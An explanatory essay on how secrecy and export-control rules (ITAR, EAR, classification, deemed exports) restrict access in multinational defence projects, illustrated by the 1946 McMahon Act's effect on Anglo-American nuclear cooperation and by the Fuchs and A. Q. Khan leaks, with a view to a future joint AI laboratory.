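# Secrecy and technology-transfer rules in multinational projects, and what they imply for a joint AI laboratory

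## How access restrictions work in a joint project

Governments sometimes develop sensitive technology together, such as fighter aircraft, satellites, space stations and fusion reactors. They share the cost and pool their engineers, but they seldom share everything they know. Each government has rules about which foreign partners, firms or people may receive a given piece of knowledge or equipment. These access restrictions come from secrecy law, export-control law and the agreements that the partners sign at the start. A joint artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory, in which several governments trained advanced models together, would need the same kind of rules, which would slow its work, raise its costs and perhaps strain relations among its members.

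American rules have the most influence in the well-documented cases, partly because American firms and agencies supplied so much of the technology, and partly because the rules still apply to that technology abroad. *Technology Transfer and Disclosure*, a chapter of the Pentagon's Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) manual on arms sales, lists their purposes: preserving American military advantages, limiting transfers that could harm US security, and keeping weapons of mass destruction from spreading and defence goods from reaching terrorists. The agency also treats properly controlled sharing as valuable, since allies who may fight beside American forces need equipment that works with theirs.

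Another reason for caution is that a government that loses confidence in a partner can stop shipping parts, but it cannot take back knowledge, such as a drawing that the partner's engineers have already copied. Restrictions can also make sharing possible, because a government will tell an ally more if the ally has promised to pass nothing on. American officials have the same obligation to foreign governments. They must protect what those governments give them in confidence, and they may not change its classification without the giver's written consent.

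### One drawing, from an American firm to a foreign engineer

Suppose an American firm designs a pump for a military aircraft that several countries are building together. An engineer at a firm in a partner country needs the drawing of the pump to design the bracket that holds it.

The American firm has to work out which rules apply to the drawing. It uses a government-issued classification guide to determine whether the drawing contains classified information, which a government has marked as secret and which only people with both official approval and a need for it may see. The firm also checks the drawing against the US Munitions List, which sets out the items covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for military goods, services and technical data. Technical data is the information needed to design, make, operate or repair a listed item.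 The official definition, eCFR's *Technical data*, explicitly includes drawings and blueprints but excludes general engineering principles taught in universities and anything already public.

If the firm cannot tell whether the pump is on the list, it can ask the State Department for a ruling. *General Policies and Processes*, another part of ITAR in the online federal regulations (eCFR), requires the department to give a preliminary response within ten working days. If the firm has no final response after 45 days, it may ask for faster handling. All of this can happen before any official considers whether the partner country should have the drawing.

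If the drawing is secret, the American government must next decide whether to disclose it to the specific foreign government involved. DSCU's *Technology Transfer, Disclosure, Export Controls, and International Programs Security* (2024), a textbook chapter from the Pentagon's university for security cooperation, lists five conditions for disclosure. The disclosure must fit American foreign policy and security aims. A leak must not create an unreasonable risk to the US military position. The recipient must protect the information about as well as the United States does. The United States must gain at least as much as the information is worth. Finally, officials may release only what the stated purpose requires.

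A secret annex to the policy also sets a maximum classification level for each country and each category of information. If the drawing exceeds that level or fails one of the conditions, officials must refuse to release it or seek an exception, normally from an interagency committee. Even if the drawing passes every test, they cannot release it until the office that originated the information consents. The partner's promise to protect it usually rests on a general security agreement, which the United States has concluded with about 72 countries.

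American officials must avoid giving a false impression that they are ready to supply secret technology. For example, if a pump is not secret but its maintenance manual is, they may not release any specific information about the pump, even a price estimate, until they have authority to release the most secret item that the partner will eventually need.

Even when a government is willing to share information with an ally, the firm needs its own export licence, which is official permission to send controlled goods, software or know-how to a foreign recipient. eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* (1993), the part of ITAR that governs this step, prescribes one form for unclassified technical data and another for classified data. The applicant, the foreign recipient, the end user and the foreign government must all sign a certificate on transfer and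 use to accompany the form for classified data. The licence covers only the items, uses and parties that it names. The firm may later send the same recipient a revised copy of the data without new approval if the changes are only editorial, but data on a redesigned pump would need it.

Firms that expect to exchange many drawings therefore ask the State Department to approve a single agreement covering the exchange. They can then share the data it covers without a licence for each document. This removes much of the repetition, but someone must still anticipate what the engineers will want to discuss and write it into the agreement.

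Access also depends on who the recipient is. For secret material, American officials need an assurance from the partner government. If an American agency has a contract with the foreign firm, they ask that government to confirm the firm's security clearance, which is a finding, after vetting, that a firm or person may handle secrets up to a given level. Separately, under the ITAR definitions reproduced in Lexaris' *Purpose and Definitions*, giving technical data to a person abroad counts as sending it to every country where she has ever held citizenship or now has permanent residence. So if an engineer grew up as a citizen of a third country, approval for her employer's country may not be enough.

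The drawing can now be sent. If it is secret, it goes through channels that both governments have approved, and officials on each side sign for the transfer. DCSA, the Pentagon agency that oversees security at defence firms, explains this process for American contractors in *International Transfers*. Each sheet is marked with its classification and permitted uses. The engineer may use the drawing only for the bracket. The State Department must give written approval before she shows it to a subcontractor or a colleague from another country, because the United States keeps control of onward transfer.

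### Secrecy law, export control, and talk

Classification and export control are different laws, but they overlap, and both apply to a secret drawing. Classification keeps information from nearly everyone, including most citizens of the country that owns it. Export control restricts access by foreigners. American engineers without security clearances may be free to share an unclassified drawing of a military pump with each other, but still need a licence to show it to a close ally.

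Export control has two main branches, ITAR and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR are the Commerce Department's rules for civilian goods and technology that also have military uses.

| | Classification | ITAR | EAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who administers it | The agency where the secret originates | State Department | Commerce Department |
| What it covers | Official information marked as secret | Military goods, services and technical data | Mainly civilian items that also have military uses |
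| Whom it keeps out | Anyone without clearance and a need to know | Foreign persons without approval or an exemption | Foreign persons, depending on item, destination, user and use |
| Which nationality counts | The ceiling for the person's own government | Every citizenship past or present, and current permanent residence | The most recent citizenship or permanent residence |

The EAR cover more items and are usually less strict. DSCU gives the example of a pencil, which is formally subject to export control although hardly anyone needs permission to carry one abroad. Whether a more sensitive item needs a licence depends on its number on the Commerce list, where it is going, who will use it, and for what. Hollis and Maynard (2015) applied these tests to fusion research at Los Alamos National Laboratory in *Export Control Requirements for Tritium Processing Design and R&D*. They ruled out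 most of the entries they examined, often because these covered shipments of equipment and not research. But civilian science under a treaty can still need a licence. The laboratory held two for its work with ITER, the international fusion project: one for developing certain equipment for handling tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and one for hazard analysis for the tritium plant.

Both branches cover know-how as well as objects. Under ITAR, an American needs a licence or an exemption to describe technical data to a foreigner by telephone, as well as to send it by post. Training is also covered, since eCFR's *Defense service* includes any assistance to foreign persons in designing, making, repairing or using military items, in the United States or abroad. Handing over a password that opens encrypted technical data is covered too, under the text reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Release*.

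There is a sensible reason for this. A competent factory can copy a part from a drawing, but an hour with the designer, who can explain why the wall is that thick and which earlier versions cracked, may enable it to design the next one. One of the exemptions follows the same reasoning. When the Pentagon invites bids in writing, American firms may, without a licence, send nationals of NATO countries, Australia, Japan and Sweden unclassified drawings detailed enough to build from. The exemption does not cover design methodology, engineering analysis or manufacturing know-how.

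An export can also take place without anything crossing a border. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines exports in *Export* (2016) to include the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. This is called a deemed export, and the law treats it as an export to that person's country. New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* gives the example of an American engineer who explains controlled infrared-camera technology to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, which regulators may treat as a transfer to China. The Commerce rule matters most in laboratories with international staff, though it does not apply to foreigners with permanent residence in the United States, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*.

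The Commerce definition also distinguishes source code, the human-readable form of a program, from object code, the form that a computer runs. Only source code can be the subject of a deemed export. A foreign colleague may therefore be allowed to run a program but not to read its source code, which would make it hard for her to fix faults in the program.

### What partners bring and what they make together

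Project agreements usually separate the knowledge a partner brings (background) from the knowledge the project creates (foreground). A partner normally keeps its background and lets the others use it only as far as the project requires. Partners share the foreground more widely, on terms they settle in advance, though they may still bargain hard over who can use it outside the project.

US secrecy rules protect "foreign government information," which the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) defines to include both information that another government supplied in confidence and information that the United States produced under a joint arrangement requiring confidentiality. A result produced in an American laboratory can therefore be subject to a promise of confidentiality made to a partner.

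In practice, a project's new work soon becomes hard to separate from what its members brought to it. The engineer's bracket is new work, but its dimensions come from the pump. If her drawing reveals controlled information about the pump, she cannot simply give it to a third partner, even though the project paid for it. As a project combines more of its members' knowledge, individual members can withhold more of the joint result.

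### Five costs

Access restrictions impose costs of five kinds, and the drawing can illustrate each.

- Waiting is time spent on permission. The bracket sits unfinished while officials consider the application.
- Duplication is work done twice. The partner's firm designs a pump of its own because it cannot get the drawing.
- Exclusion shuts out partners or people. Under a Department of Defense directive, foreign staff on assignment may see only classified information at a level releasable to their own governments, so one member of a joint team may have to leave the room when the pump comes up.
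- Avoidance means changing a design or a project to escape the rules. The partners choose a pump from elsewhere, because a pump on the Munitions List normally stays under ITAR even inside a finished product that is not on the list.
- Dependence is reliance on whoever keeps the secret. The partner can fit the pump but must send it to America for serious repair, and the State Department may suspend or revoke an approval without prior notice on grounds of foreign policy.

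When a firm stops waiting for a licence and designs its own pump, duplicated work replaces the delay. If the firm then files no more applications, the licensing office's record will look better.

### Why delay is hard to attribute

Of the five, waiting seems the easiest to measure, since applications and approvals carry dates. But a review can delay the project by more or less time than the review itself takes. Suppose the licence for the pump drawing takes 60 days. If the engineer has 90 days of other work to do first, the project loses no time. If work on the whole aircraft cannot continue without her bracket, the project loses 60 days, or more if it misses its slot at a test site that is then booked until spring.

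Judging a rule's effect requires knowing what would have happened without it. Joint projects also run late because the technology fails, a parliament cuts the budget, or governments quarrel over which country gets the factory, often in the same months as a licence review. If a pump was going to fail its pressure test anyway, the aircraft would have been delayed even without the State Department's review.

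The people involved also have an interest in how delays are explained. A contractor with a design problem has a reason to blame the licensing office, and the officials who run the reviews have a reason to blame incomplete applications. Sometimes the officials are right. DSCA warns that programmes may suffer delays when contracts fail to specify the exporter, the service, the end use and the end user for which a firm claims an exemption. Even then, it is unclear whether to attribute the delay to the firm, which made the mistake, or to the rule, which required the paperwork.

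Good evidence that secrecy caused delay would be a dated record of work that stopped for lack of permission and resumed when permission came, or a comparison with similar work in the same project that needed no permission. Participants' general complaints are weaker evidence, though still useful when people on both sides of the restriction make them. Any comparison is also limited because the same project may not have been possible without the restrictions. If the American government would have kept the pump to itself unless it could control who saw the drawing, then there would have been no joint aircraft without that rule.

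## The 1946 Atomic Energy Act and Britain's bomb

Britain and the United States worked together on the atomic bomb during the Second World War, in a project that the Americans led and largely paid for. A year after the war, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, or McMahon Act, which made most further sharing illegal. Britain built its own bomb, tested it in 1952, and regained broad access to American nuclear work only in 1958. The restriction was unusually harsh because it shut out a partner that had helped create the knowledge being restricted.

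### Promises that Congress had not seen

Britain was the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* recounts that a committee of British scientists set out the necessary steps in July 1941, and the government accepted its advice within weeks. President Franklin Roosevelt proposed a joint project, but the British believed they were ahead and showed no enthusiasm. One of Churchill's advisers had already warned him against putting Britain at another country's mercy. A year later, the American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project and the Americans were now reluctant to collaborate, while Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant.

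Roosevelt and Churchill set the terms of atomic cooperation in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. The two countries would pool their efforts, tell third parties nothing, and use the bomb only with each other's consent. A Combined Policy Committee, which included Canada, oversaw the work. In a second document, signed at Hyde Park in 1944, the two leaders promised full military and civilian collaboration after the war until both sides agreed to end it.

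Roosevelt told no member of his government about the Hyde Park paper. When the British later sent Washington a photocopy, General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, questioned whether it was authentic, according to the UK Defence Journal. Truman's administration kept the wartime agreements from Congress during the debate on the new law. In the WGBH television interview *McMahon Act and the Sharing of Nuclear Information*, a British diplomat who negotiated with the Americans throughout these years recalled that his embassy did not know Congress hadn't been told, and that it did little lobbying there for fear of going behind the administration's back. He doubted that disclosure would have changed the result, because so many members of Congress thought of atomic energy as an American secret.

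American publications encouraged that belief. Lee (2022) observes in *Crucial?* that Britain was invisible in the Smyth Report, the US government's account of the project, and that the Manhattan Project's official history rated the British technical and engineering contribution as "practically nil". Few British scientists who had worked on the bomb would have agreed. But a legislator who relied on these accounts had no reason to think that passing the law would break a promise or deprive anyone of their own work.

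### How the bill changed

Senator Brien McMahon's bill was mainly about transferring control of the American programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. In its original form, it also offered some exchange of scientific information with other countries. In February 1946, while the bill was still before Congress, the public learned of a Soviet spy network in Canada whose sources included the British physicist Alan Nunn May. The news helped those who wanted tighter control of information, and the section headed "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information".

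The final text created a category called restricted data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction), and using that material to generate power. The only exception was data that the Commission chose to release. Unlike ordinary classified information, restricted data was secret as soon as someone produced it, without an official having to classify it, and passing it on could carry the death penalty.

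Truman signed the Act on 1 August 1946, and it took effect on 1 January 1947. In February 1947, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947), the department's Dean Acheson told the British and Canadians that under the Act the United States could exchange no information about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective safeguards existed against destructive uses. Such a declaration depended on an international control scheme that the Soviet Union was resisting at the United Nations. The committee did not meet again for ten months.

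### Britain goes ahead alone

The British programme was under way before the Act, so the Act can explain only part of it. According to a British Academy chronology, on 18 December 1945 ministers authorised a reactor to produce plutonium, more than seven months before Truman signed the Act. In October 1946 they argued about whether to build a plant to enrich uranium, which means increasing the share of the isotope that can fuel a bomb. The finance and trade ministers said the country could not afford the £30–40 million it would cost over five years, but Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, insisted on a British bomb and prevailed. On 8 January 1947, a week after the Act took effect, a small group of ministers that excluded those who had objected to the cost met in secret and authorised work on the weapon itself.

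Bevin's reasons went beyond the loss of American information. He had just had a bruising telephone call with the American secretary of state, and he wanted no future British foreign secretary to be spoken to that way. *The collapse and resurrection of the Anglo-American nuclear relationship, 1945-1958* (Holmes, 2016) cites cabinet papers from December 1946 in which the prime minister, Clement Attlee, gave priority to international control but ruled out accepting an American monopoly if control failed. Britain would probably have wanted some bomb-making capacity of its own even if the American law had been generous. The Act removed the option of building that capacity with American help or settling for a share in a common programme.

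### The bargain of January 1948

By late 1947 the American programme was short of uranium and needed ore from Britain, which was receiving half of the Belgian Congo's ore under wartime arrangements. Members of Congress had also been annoyed to learn that the Quebec Agreement required British consent before the United States could use its own bomb.

On 7 January 1948, the three governments agreed on a *modus vivendi*, a temporary way of working together. They recorded it in the committee's minutes because American lawyers advised that this form did not need the Senate's approval. The text, which the State Department later published in *Foreign Relations, 1948, Volume I*, cancelled all earlier atomic agreements among the three countries, except a few on matters such as patents and ore purchases. This ended Britain's right of consent. All Congo ore in 1948 and 1949 would go to the United States,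 and if American reserves still ran low, Britain would supply more from its own stock.

Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, explained the outcome to the congressional committee on atomic energy two weeks later. According to Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, the British had arrived with about 3,200 tons of uranium in stock and orders not to ship any of it. They went home halfway through the talks to consult their superiors and returned ready to concede. He said of the exchange of information, "We stand to learn more than we give." Lovett was trying to win over a suspicious committee, so he had reason to make the deal sound one-sided in America's favor, but the terms support his account.

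Britain received cooperation in agreed areas, to the extent that each country's laws permitted. The committee approved nine areas, including the design of reactors that use the heat they generate and the detection of distant nuclear explosions. Weapon design was not among them. David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, warned at the outset that the areas were broad and that each topic within them would need its own check against the law.

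Six months later the results were mixed. A team of American scientists had visited England to study reactor design, and Lilienthal was pleased with how much their hosts had shown them. The State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1948) show that work on detecting explosions had not started. A Pentagon official accepted that his department was responsible. This is a clear instance of waiting, since both governments had approved the exchange and wanted it.

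The scientists also came home from England with the less welcome report that British plutonium production seemed to be aimed at weapons. The British had told the State Department as much in March, and Lovett said he had never assumed otherwise. Even so, the State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the American Members* (1948) record a decision that the United States should not propose adding to the nine areas, and would consider a formal British request only after consulting Congress.

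### From the failed talks to the 1958 agreement

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, years before many Americans had expected. Britain pressed for complete collaboration, including on weapons, but it had little left to offer, because the 1948 arrangement had already given the Americans the ore they wanted and freed them from the consent clause. Brown thinks a joint programme had only a small chance at this point. That chance disappeared in February 1950, when the British physicist Klaus Fuchs was exposed as a Soviet spy. Acheson, by then secretary of state, wrote in his memoirs that the talks went into "a deep freezer" and stayed there for the rest of his time in office.

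Britain exploded a plutonium bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952. Churchill, prime minister again, hoped this success would persuade the Americans to resume cooperation. But within a month the United States had tested a thermonuclear device, which gets much of its energy from fusion and can be far more powerful. American politicians saw little to gain from a partner that had only just learned to build the earlier type of bomb.

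Congress loosened the law in stages. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed the United States to give allies some information for military planning about the outside of its weapons and their effects, but not about how to build them. The United States and Britain reached an agreement on this basis in June 1955. Their leaders resumed talks on strategy early in 1957, after a bitter quarrel over the Suez crisis. That autumn the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also reach American cities. Harold Macmillan, the new British prime minister, wrote to President Dwight Eisenhower to suggest that the two countries pool their efforts, and Eisenhower agreed to seek a change in the law.

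Congress amended the Act in 1958, and the United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July. According to Disarmament Diplomacy, the two governments exchange classified information under the agreement to improve each other's ability to design, develop and manufacture atomic weapons. Britain also obtained the design of an American submarine reactor. A 1959 amendment extended the arrangement to nuclear materials.

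### How much time the cut-off cost

Almost seven years passed between the decision to build the plutonium reactor and the British test. The Act could account for only part of that time. Comparing what the British knew in 1946 with what they still had to build gives some idea of how much.

British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, and they brought home a good understanding of how the weapon worked. One of them, William Penney, led the design of the British version. The British knew much less about the factories that made the material for the bombs. Margaret Gowing, described in the obituary *Margaret Mary Gowing* as Britain's first official historian of the nuclear age, noted that the Americans had let no British scientist into the plants that produced plutonium. Some British scientists had worked on reactors in Canada, and a small research reactor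 was running at Harwell, the British research centre, by the start of 1948. But it produced very little power, and making plutonium for bombs requires a large industrial reactor and another plant beside it to extract the plutonium from highly radioactive fuel. Britain also had little experience of separating uranium isotopes on an industrial scale.

According to Gowing's official history, *Independence and Deterrence* (1974), Britain chose plutonium for its first bomb partly because the scientists who had worked on the Manhattan Project favoured it. A reactor that ran on natural uranium would also cost less than an enrichment plant, which would take several years to build.

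The timing of the test depended mainly on the reactor and its chemical plant. The first large reactor, at Windscale on the north-west coast of England, started up in October 1950, and Britain had its first plutonium metal early in 1952, only months before the test. By then the British designers who had worked at Los Alamos had been home for six years. More information about weapons would have done little to bring the test forward without plutonium for the bomb.

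The delay in building the factories is harder to explain, because the plants Britain lacked information about were also the ones that needed the most money, steel and labour. The American record helps to separate the effect of missing information from that of scarce resources. The Manhattan Project built its first full-scale plutonium reactor in about a year during the war, without any earlier plant to copy. Its engineers knew no more at the start than the British did in 1946, and probably less, but they had vastly greater resources and first claim on them, while Britain was rebuilding a nearly bankrupt economy. The Soviet Union had material from Fuchs and spared no expense, yet it still needed about four years after the war to test a bomb.

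The hydrogen bomb is a different test, since Britain could take much less from its wartime work. Churchill's government decided to build one in July 1954. Britain exploded a series of large devices from 1957 and had a working design by 1958, less than four years after the decision. The Americans had needed nearly three years from Truman's order of January 1950 to their first test. The British had the advantage of knowing that such a weapon was possible, and could learn something from the debris of other countries' explosions. But if ignorance of American designs had been the main obstacle, the gap between the British and American timelines would probably have been bigger.

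These comparisons suggest that American plant designs and operating experience would have saved Britain some months, and perhaps a year or two, in building its first bomb. This estimate is an inference from dates, and the true figure could be larger if British engineers spent much of the late 1940s on problems the Americans had already solved. It also assumes that Britain would still have built everything itself. If the United States had supplied finished bombs, Britain could have had them much sooner.

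The cost of duplication is clearer. Britain paid for its own reactors, plutonium works, weapons laboratory and eventually an enrichment plant at Capenhurst, when rationing and debt left little to spare. British officials also spent most of a decade negotiating for information about plants that their own engineers were meanwhile learning to build.

### The cooperation that continued

Some nuclear cooperation continued after the Act, although some accounts, including the UK Defence Journal's, say that it all ended. Acheson told the partners in February 1947 that the law would not, for the present, affect the joint committee or the joint agency that bought uranium. Cooperation on intelligence also continued without a break, and the British negotiator pointed out in his WGBH interview that one cannot monitor another country's explosions without learning quite a bit about the weapons. Scientists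 who had become friends during the war still talked to each other. Even after the Fuchs case, American specialists spent nearly two weeks at Harwell in the spring of 1951 at a conference on instruments, under the exchange programme set up in 1948.

The two air forces were closer still. Ball (1995) argues in *Military nuclear relations between the United States and Great Britain* that friendly relations between senior officers kept up British hopes of cooperation and gave the Americans a way to influence British nuclear policy. The two countries' defence ministers reached a first agreement on joint nuclear targeting in March 1954, before Congress relaxed the law. Between 1955 and 1958 the United States equipped British bombers to carry American atomic and thermonuclear weapons.

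These contacts mattered, but they did little for the engineers at Windscale. According to the negotiator, work continued in fields where the Americans had their own interest, above all raw materials. Britain needed help with plutonium production, where the Americans hesitated most. Supplying complete American bombs also taught the British less than drawings would have, because a crew needs to know only a bomb's size, weight and fittings to load it.

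The restriction also affected Britain's dealings with France. Several French scientists had worked with the British since 1940, including in Canada during the war. Britain had made agreements with them, but it had also promised the Americans not to disclose information to others without consultation, and the Americans objected because the head of the French programme was a communist. The negotiator found this embarrassing, though he thought the French understood that the Americans were withholding information from both countries. By accepting limits on what it could pass on, Britain had given up part of its freedom to cooperate with others, though it received little in return for most of this period.

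### Did exclusion make Britain a better partner?

Some of those who built the British plants came to see the Act as a benefit. Christopher Hinton, the engineer in charge of producing the fissile material, said it would make the British think for themselves. By 1958 Britain had reactors, an enrichment plant and tested weapons, and no longer needed some of the information it had asked for ten years earlier.

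The negotiator recalled that when the two weapons laboratories compared their work after the 1958 agreement, the British had kept up in basic science and early applied science, and in some respects had moved ahead, but were "miles behind" in engineering. Each side therefore had something to learn from the other. He was a British official who had spent years arguing for the exchange and may have been generous to his own side, but his admission about engineering makes the rest of his account more believable.

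The law also rewarded independent success. Under the 1958 amendment, the United States could share sensitive weapon-design information only with an ally that had already made substantial progress in developing atomic weapons. Only Britain qualified at the time, and it would not have qualified if it had simply waited for American help after 1946.

This does not show that exclusion was good for Britain overall, or that it produced the agreement. Britain was already a capable partner in 1943, before it was excluded, and would have learned from the Americans if cooperation had continued. Its own bomb did not persuade Congress to resume cooperation in 1952. Cooperation resumed after Sputnik alarmed Washington, at a time when Eisenhower and Macmillan, who had worked together in the war, both wanted it. British competence made the exchange worthwhile, but Sputnik had more influence on its timing.

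Britain paid heavily to duplicate American work, but its independence did not last, and it ended up depending on American work in some of the most important areas. Ball concludes that the British nuclear force was becoming subordinate to the American one even before the negotiations over American missiles, and Holmes reads the 1958 agreement as the point where Britain gave up the aim of a truly independent deterrent. In one small example, British naval engineers received a working American design for a submarine reactor and lost some time on improvements that proved disappointing.

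### What the United States gained and lost

The United States got much of what it wanted. By 1948 it had the ore and could use its weapons without asking London. The security argument was also serious. Fuchs had passed information about the bomb from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, and American officials had grounds to doubt British vetting. But he had learned it under the wartime arrangements, so the 1946 Act came too late to protect it.

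The Act failed to preserve the American monopoly beyond three years. The British negotiator considered its reasoning "patently wrong". He pointed out that by the time Congress relaxed the law, Britain had its own enrichment plant and had exploded bombs, the Soviet Union was well ahead with its programme, and France was starting one. The Act may still have slowed some of these countries, and it kept details of later American designs from Britain while British security was weak. The benefit of withholding those details is hard to judge, because nobody can say which of them would have leaked.

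The United States also went without British research for a decade, and its closest ally repeated American work with scarce money that it could have spent on conventional forces. Brown attributes Britain's decision to become a nuclear power partly to fear of the Soviet Union and a wish for status, but also to distrust of the United States. The Act had given Britain good reason for that distrust, and it also weakened Washington's influence over the British bomb. In July 1948 Lovett was already wondering whether the Americans and Canadians might persuade Britain to store its future bombs in Canada. In a joint programme, the United States could have negotiated over where to put the bombs before Britain had built any.

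## Leaks through partners' staff

Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the main secrets of the atomic bomb while he worked in the United States as a member of the wartime British team. Access restrictions exist to prevent leaks like his. Two later cases also involved foreign staff on joint projects. A. Q. Khan learned how to enrich uranium while working at a Dutch subcontractor and took the knowledge to Pakistan. South Korea investigated Indonesian engineers over data on a fighter jet that Indonesia's government was helping to pay for. Whether these cases show that partners are the weak point of shared projects depends on which safeguard failed in each one and how often secrets leak from projects without partners.

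### Fuchs and the British assurance

Fuchs fled from Germany to Britain in 1933. The physicist Rudolf Peierls wanted him for British atomic research. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes Peierls recalling that officials at first forbade him to tell Fuchs what the work was about. A theoretician can hardly calculate anything useful without knowing that, and in 1941 Fuchs joined the project with a clearance. By then the British government knew that Gestapo reports named Fuchs as a Communist, but it could not check them.

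General Groves insisted that Britain clear its own scientists before they joined the Manhattan Project, according to the Nuclear Museum. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), by the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the American programme, reports that the Americans accepted written assurances about Fuchs, Alan Nunn May and a third physicist, Bruno Pontecorvo. They did not ask what evidence supported the assurances, because Britain was a sovereign state and the Quebec Agreement had set no method of vetting. The FBI could not investigate the scientists on its own initiative either. According to its file on the case, it had agreed in April 1943 to investigate nobody connected with the bomb unless military intelligence asked it to.

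In New York, Fuchs worked on gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium, and was one of three British scientists who could see every part of that work at Columbia University. From August 1944 to June 1946 he was at Los Alamos, where he helped make the first bombs and heard early ideas about a hydrogen bomb. He passed detailed written data on the enrichment process and the weapons to the Soviet Union. The United States had built three enrichment plants, each using a different process, before it learned that diffusion worked best, and the Soviet Union could skip that experiment.

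The Joint Committee estimated that Fuchs and three other spies together advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. It reached this figure by imagining how far ahead the American project would have been if it had started with the same information. The committee was alarmed about espionage and had little reason to guess low. *Official U.S. Discussions* (The Press, 1950) reported that Earl Long, a chemist who had worked with Fuchs, thought Fuchs alone knew enough to save the Soviet Union a year.

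Nunn May gained access through the same security gap. He worked in Montreal, visited the Chicago laboratory three times, and gave a Soviet officer samples of uranium and a report on what he knew about atomic energy. A cipher clerk who defected from the Soviet embassy in Ottawa helped expose him.

Fuchs went undetected for longer. Decoded Soviet telegrams pointed to a spy codenamed REST, and the FBI identified him as Fuchs in August 1949, when the Atomic Energy Commission sent it a wartime paper by Fuchs that REST had handed over. British police arrested him on 2 February 1950, and a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

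Vetting was the safeguard that failed. The project also divided its work into compartments, so that only a few hundred of its roughly 200,000 people knew enough to give the Soviet Union a broad picture. This limited how many people could do great damage, but it didn't protect the project once one of them was a spy. American vetting might not have caught Fuchs either, since he had spent most of his life in Germany, where no Allied investigator could go. But the Americans did not try to vet him, and they were slow to learn from the result. In November 1947 the Commission cleared Fuchs again for a visit without an FBI check, although the FBI read the 1946 Act as requiring one. Three days after his arrest, the Commission's general manager said that it still accepted British and Canadian clearances, "just as they accept ours."

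The FBI proposed that a partner's security service send a written report with each future clearance. American officials also pressed Britain to make its atomic workers sign statements that they had never been Communists. Herbert Morrison, the foreign secretary, doubted that this was useful. Fuchs's case supports his doubt, because Fuchs had signed the Official Secrets Act and had a reputation for following security rules scrupulously. Britain made a more serious reform when it introduced full background investigations, first for new applicants and then for people already in the programme.

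Fuchs's arrest stalled the talks on closer atomic cooperation, but British government historians argue in *What's the Context?* (2020) that it did not change the fundamentals. A State Department record gives the arrest more weight. In it, Acheson told Morrison that the administration had twice been about to ask Congress to loosen the 1946 Act, and that the Fuchs case had intervened the first time. The two accounts can both be right, because Arneson says in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* that the Act itself held back American information. The arrest therefore mainly deprived Britain of a chance to have the Act loosened.

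The Fuchs case also revealed a weakness in joint investigations. An FBI agent reached London the day after Fuchs's arrest, but the British did not let the bureau question him until 20 May. The head of MI5, Britain's security service, explained that the law forbade such questioning before the trial and that a new interrogator might lose Fuchs's trust. The FBI complained that the wait had hampered its search for his American contacts. When its agents questioned him, he identified his courier, Harry Gold, from photographs.

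### Khan at a Dutch subcontractor

Urenco is a uranium enrichment company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up under the Treaty of Almelo. Its gas centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the isotopes, and can make bomb material as well as reactor fuel. From 1972 to 1975 A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Delft and Leuven, worked for FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that developed centrifuge technology for the Dutch side.

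All three governments had to approve access by anyone from a fourth country. They never considered Khan, because nobody told their joint commission about him. *Part 1: the Khan Affair* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the case, attributes this to a security officer whom the Dutch later forced into retirement. The file is inconsistent about Khan's clearance. One passage says he was cleared only for "restricted" documents, a low grade, and was given secret work because of a misunderstanding, while another says he was cleared for secret material. He may have held a Dutch clearance that did not cover Urenco's own material.

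In practice, he had much wider access than a translator or metallurgist needed. He spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge and several days in a part of the Almelo site called the "brain box." Staff saw him in the production area with a writing pad. FDO let him take documents home, where his wife helped with the translations. Security concerns led to his removal from the centrifuge project in 1975, and he left for Pakistan the same year. It emerged only later that he had also asked colleagues to photograph centrifuge drawings for him.

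The file contains no sign that Khan took the job in order to spy. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, two years after he started, and this may have changed his mind about what to do with his knowledge. A single check at hiring would have missed such a change. Officials also used the clearance system to judge whether a person could keep Dutch secrets. They assumed that anyone who passed could safely see technology that would help a country build a bomb, though that is a separate question. At the time, few people thought Pakistan was likely to try to build one.

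A secret Dutch report of 1979 concluded that Khan had been able to collect all the centrifuge knowledge FDO possessed, according to Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), a Dutch archive on nuclear power. The campaign group Stop Wapenhandel lists three older centrifuge models whose designs he is thought to have taken, and cites experts who saw traces of a newer one, the 4-M, in Pakistan's P-1 centrifuge. Khan became head of Pakistan's enrichment project and kept writing to former colleagues for more information. *A.Q. Khan, Urenco and the proliferation of nuclear weapons technology* (Boer, vd Keur and colleagues, 2004) concludes that some of them helped him knowingly and others without realising it. In 2004 he confessed to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran.

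The Netherlands had reason to worry about Khan in 1975, but its partners learned of the problem only four years later. When Margaret Thatcher was asked in Parliament why the Dutch had not told Britain, she replied that the Dutch inquiry had examined how far Dutch officials had understood what Khan was doing (Hansard, 1980). Between 1975 and 1979, Khan could still travel to the Netherlands, and Pakistan bought 6,200 steel tubes, probably for centrifuges. An earlier warning would not have taken back what he knew, but it might have made suppliers and former colleagues more careful.

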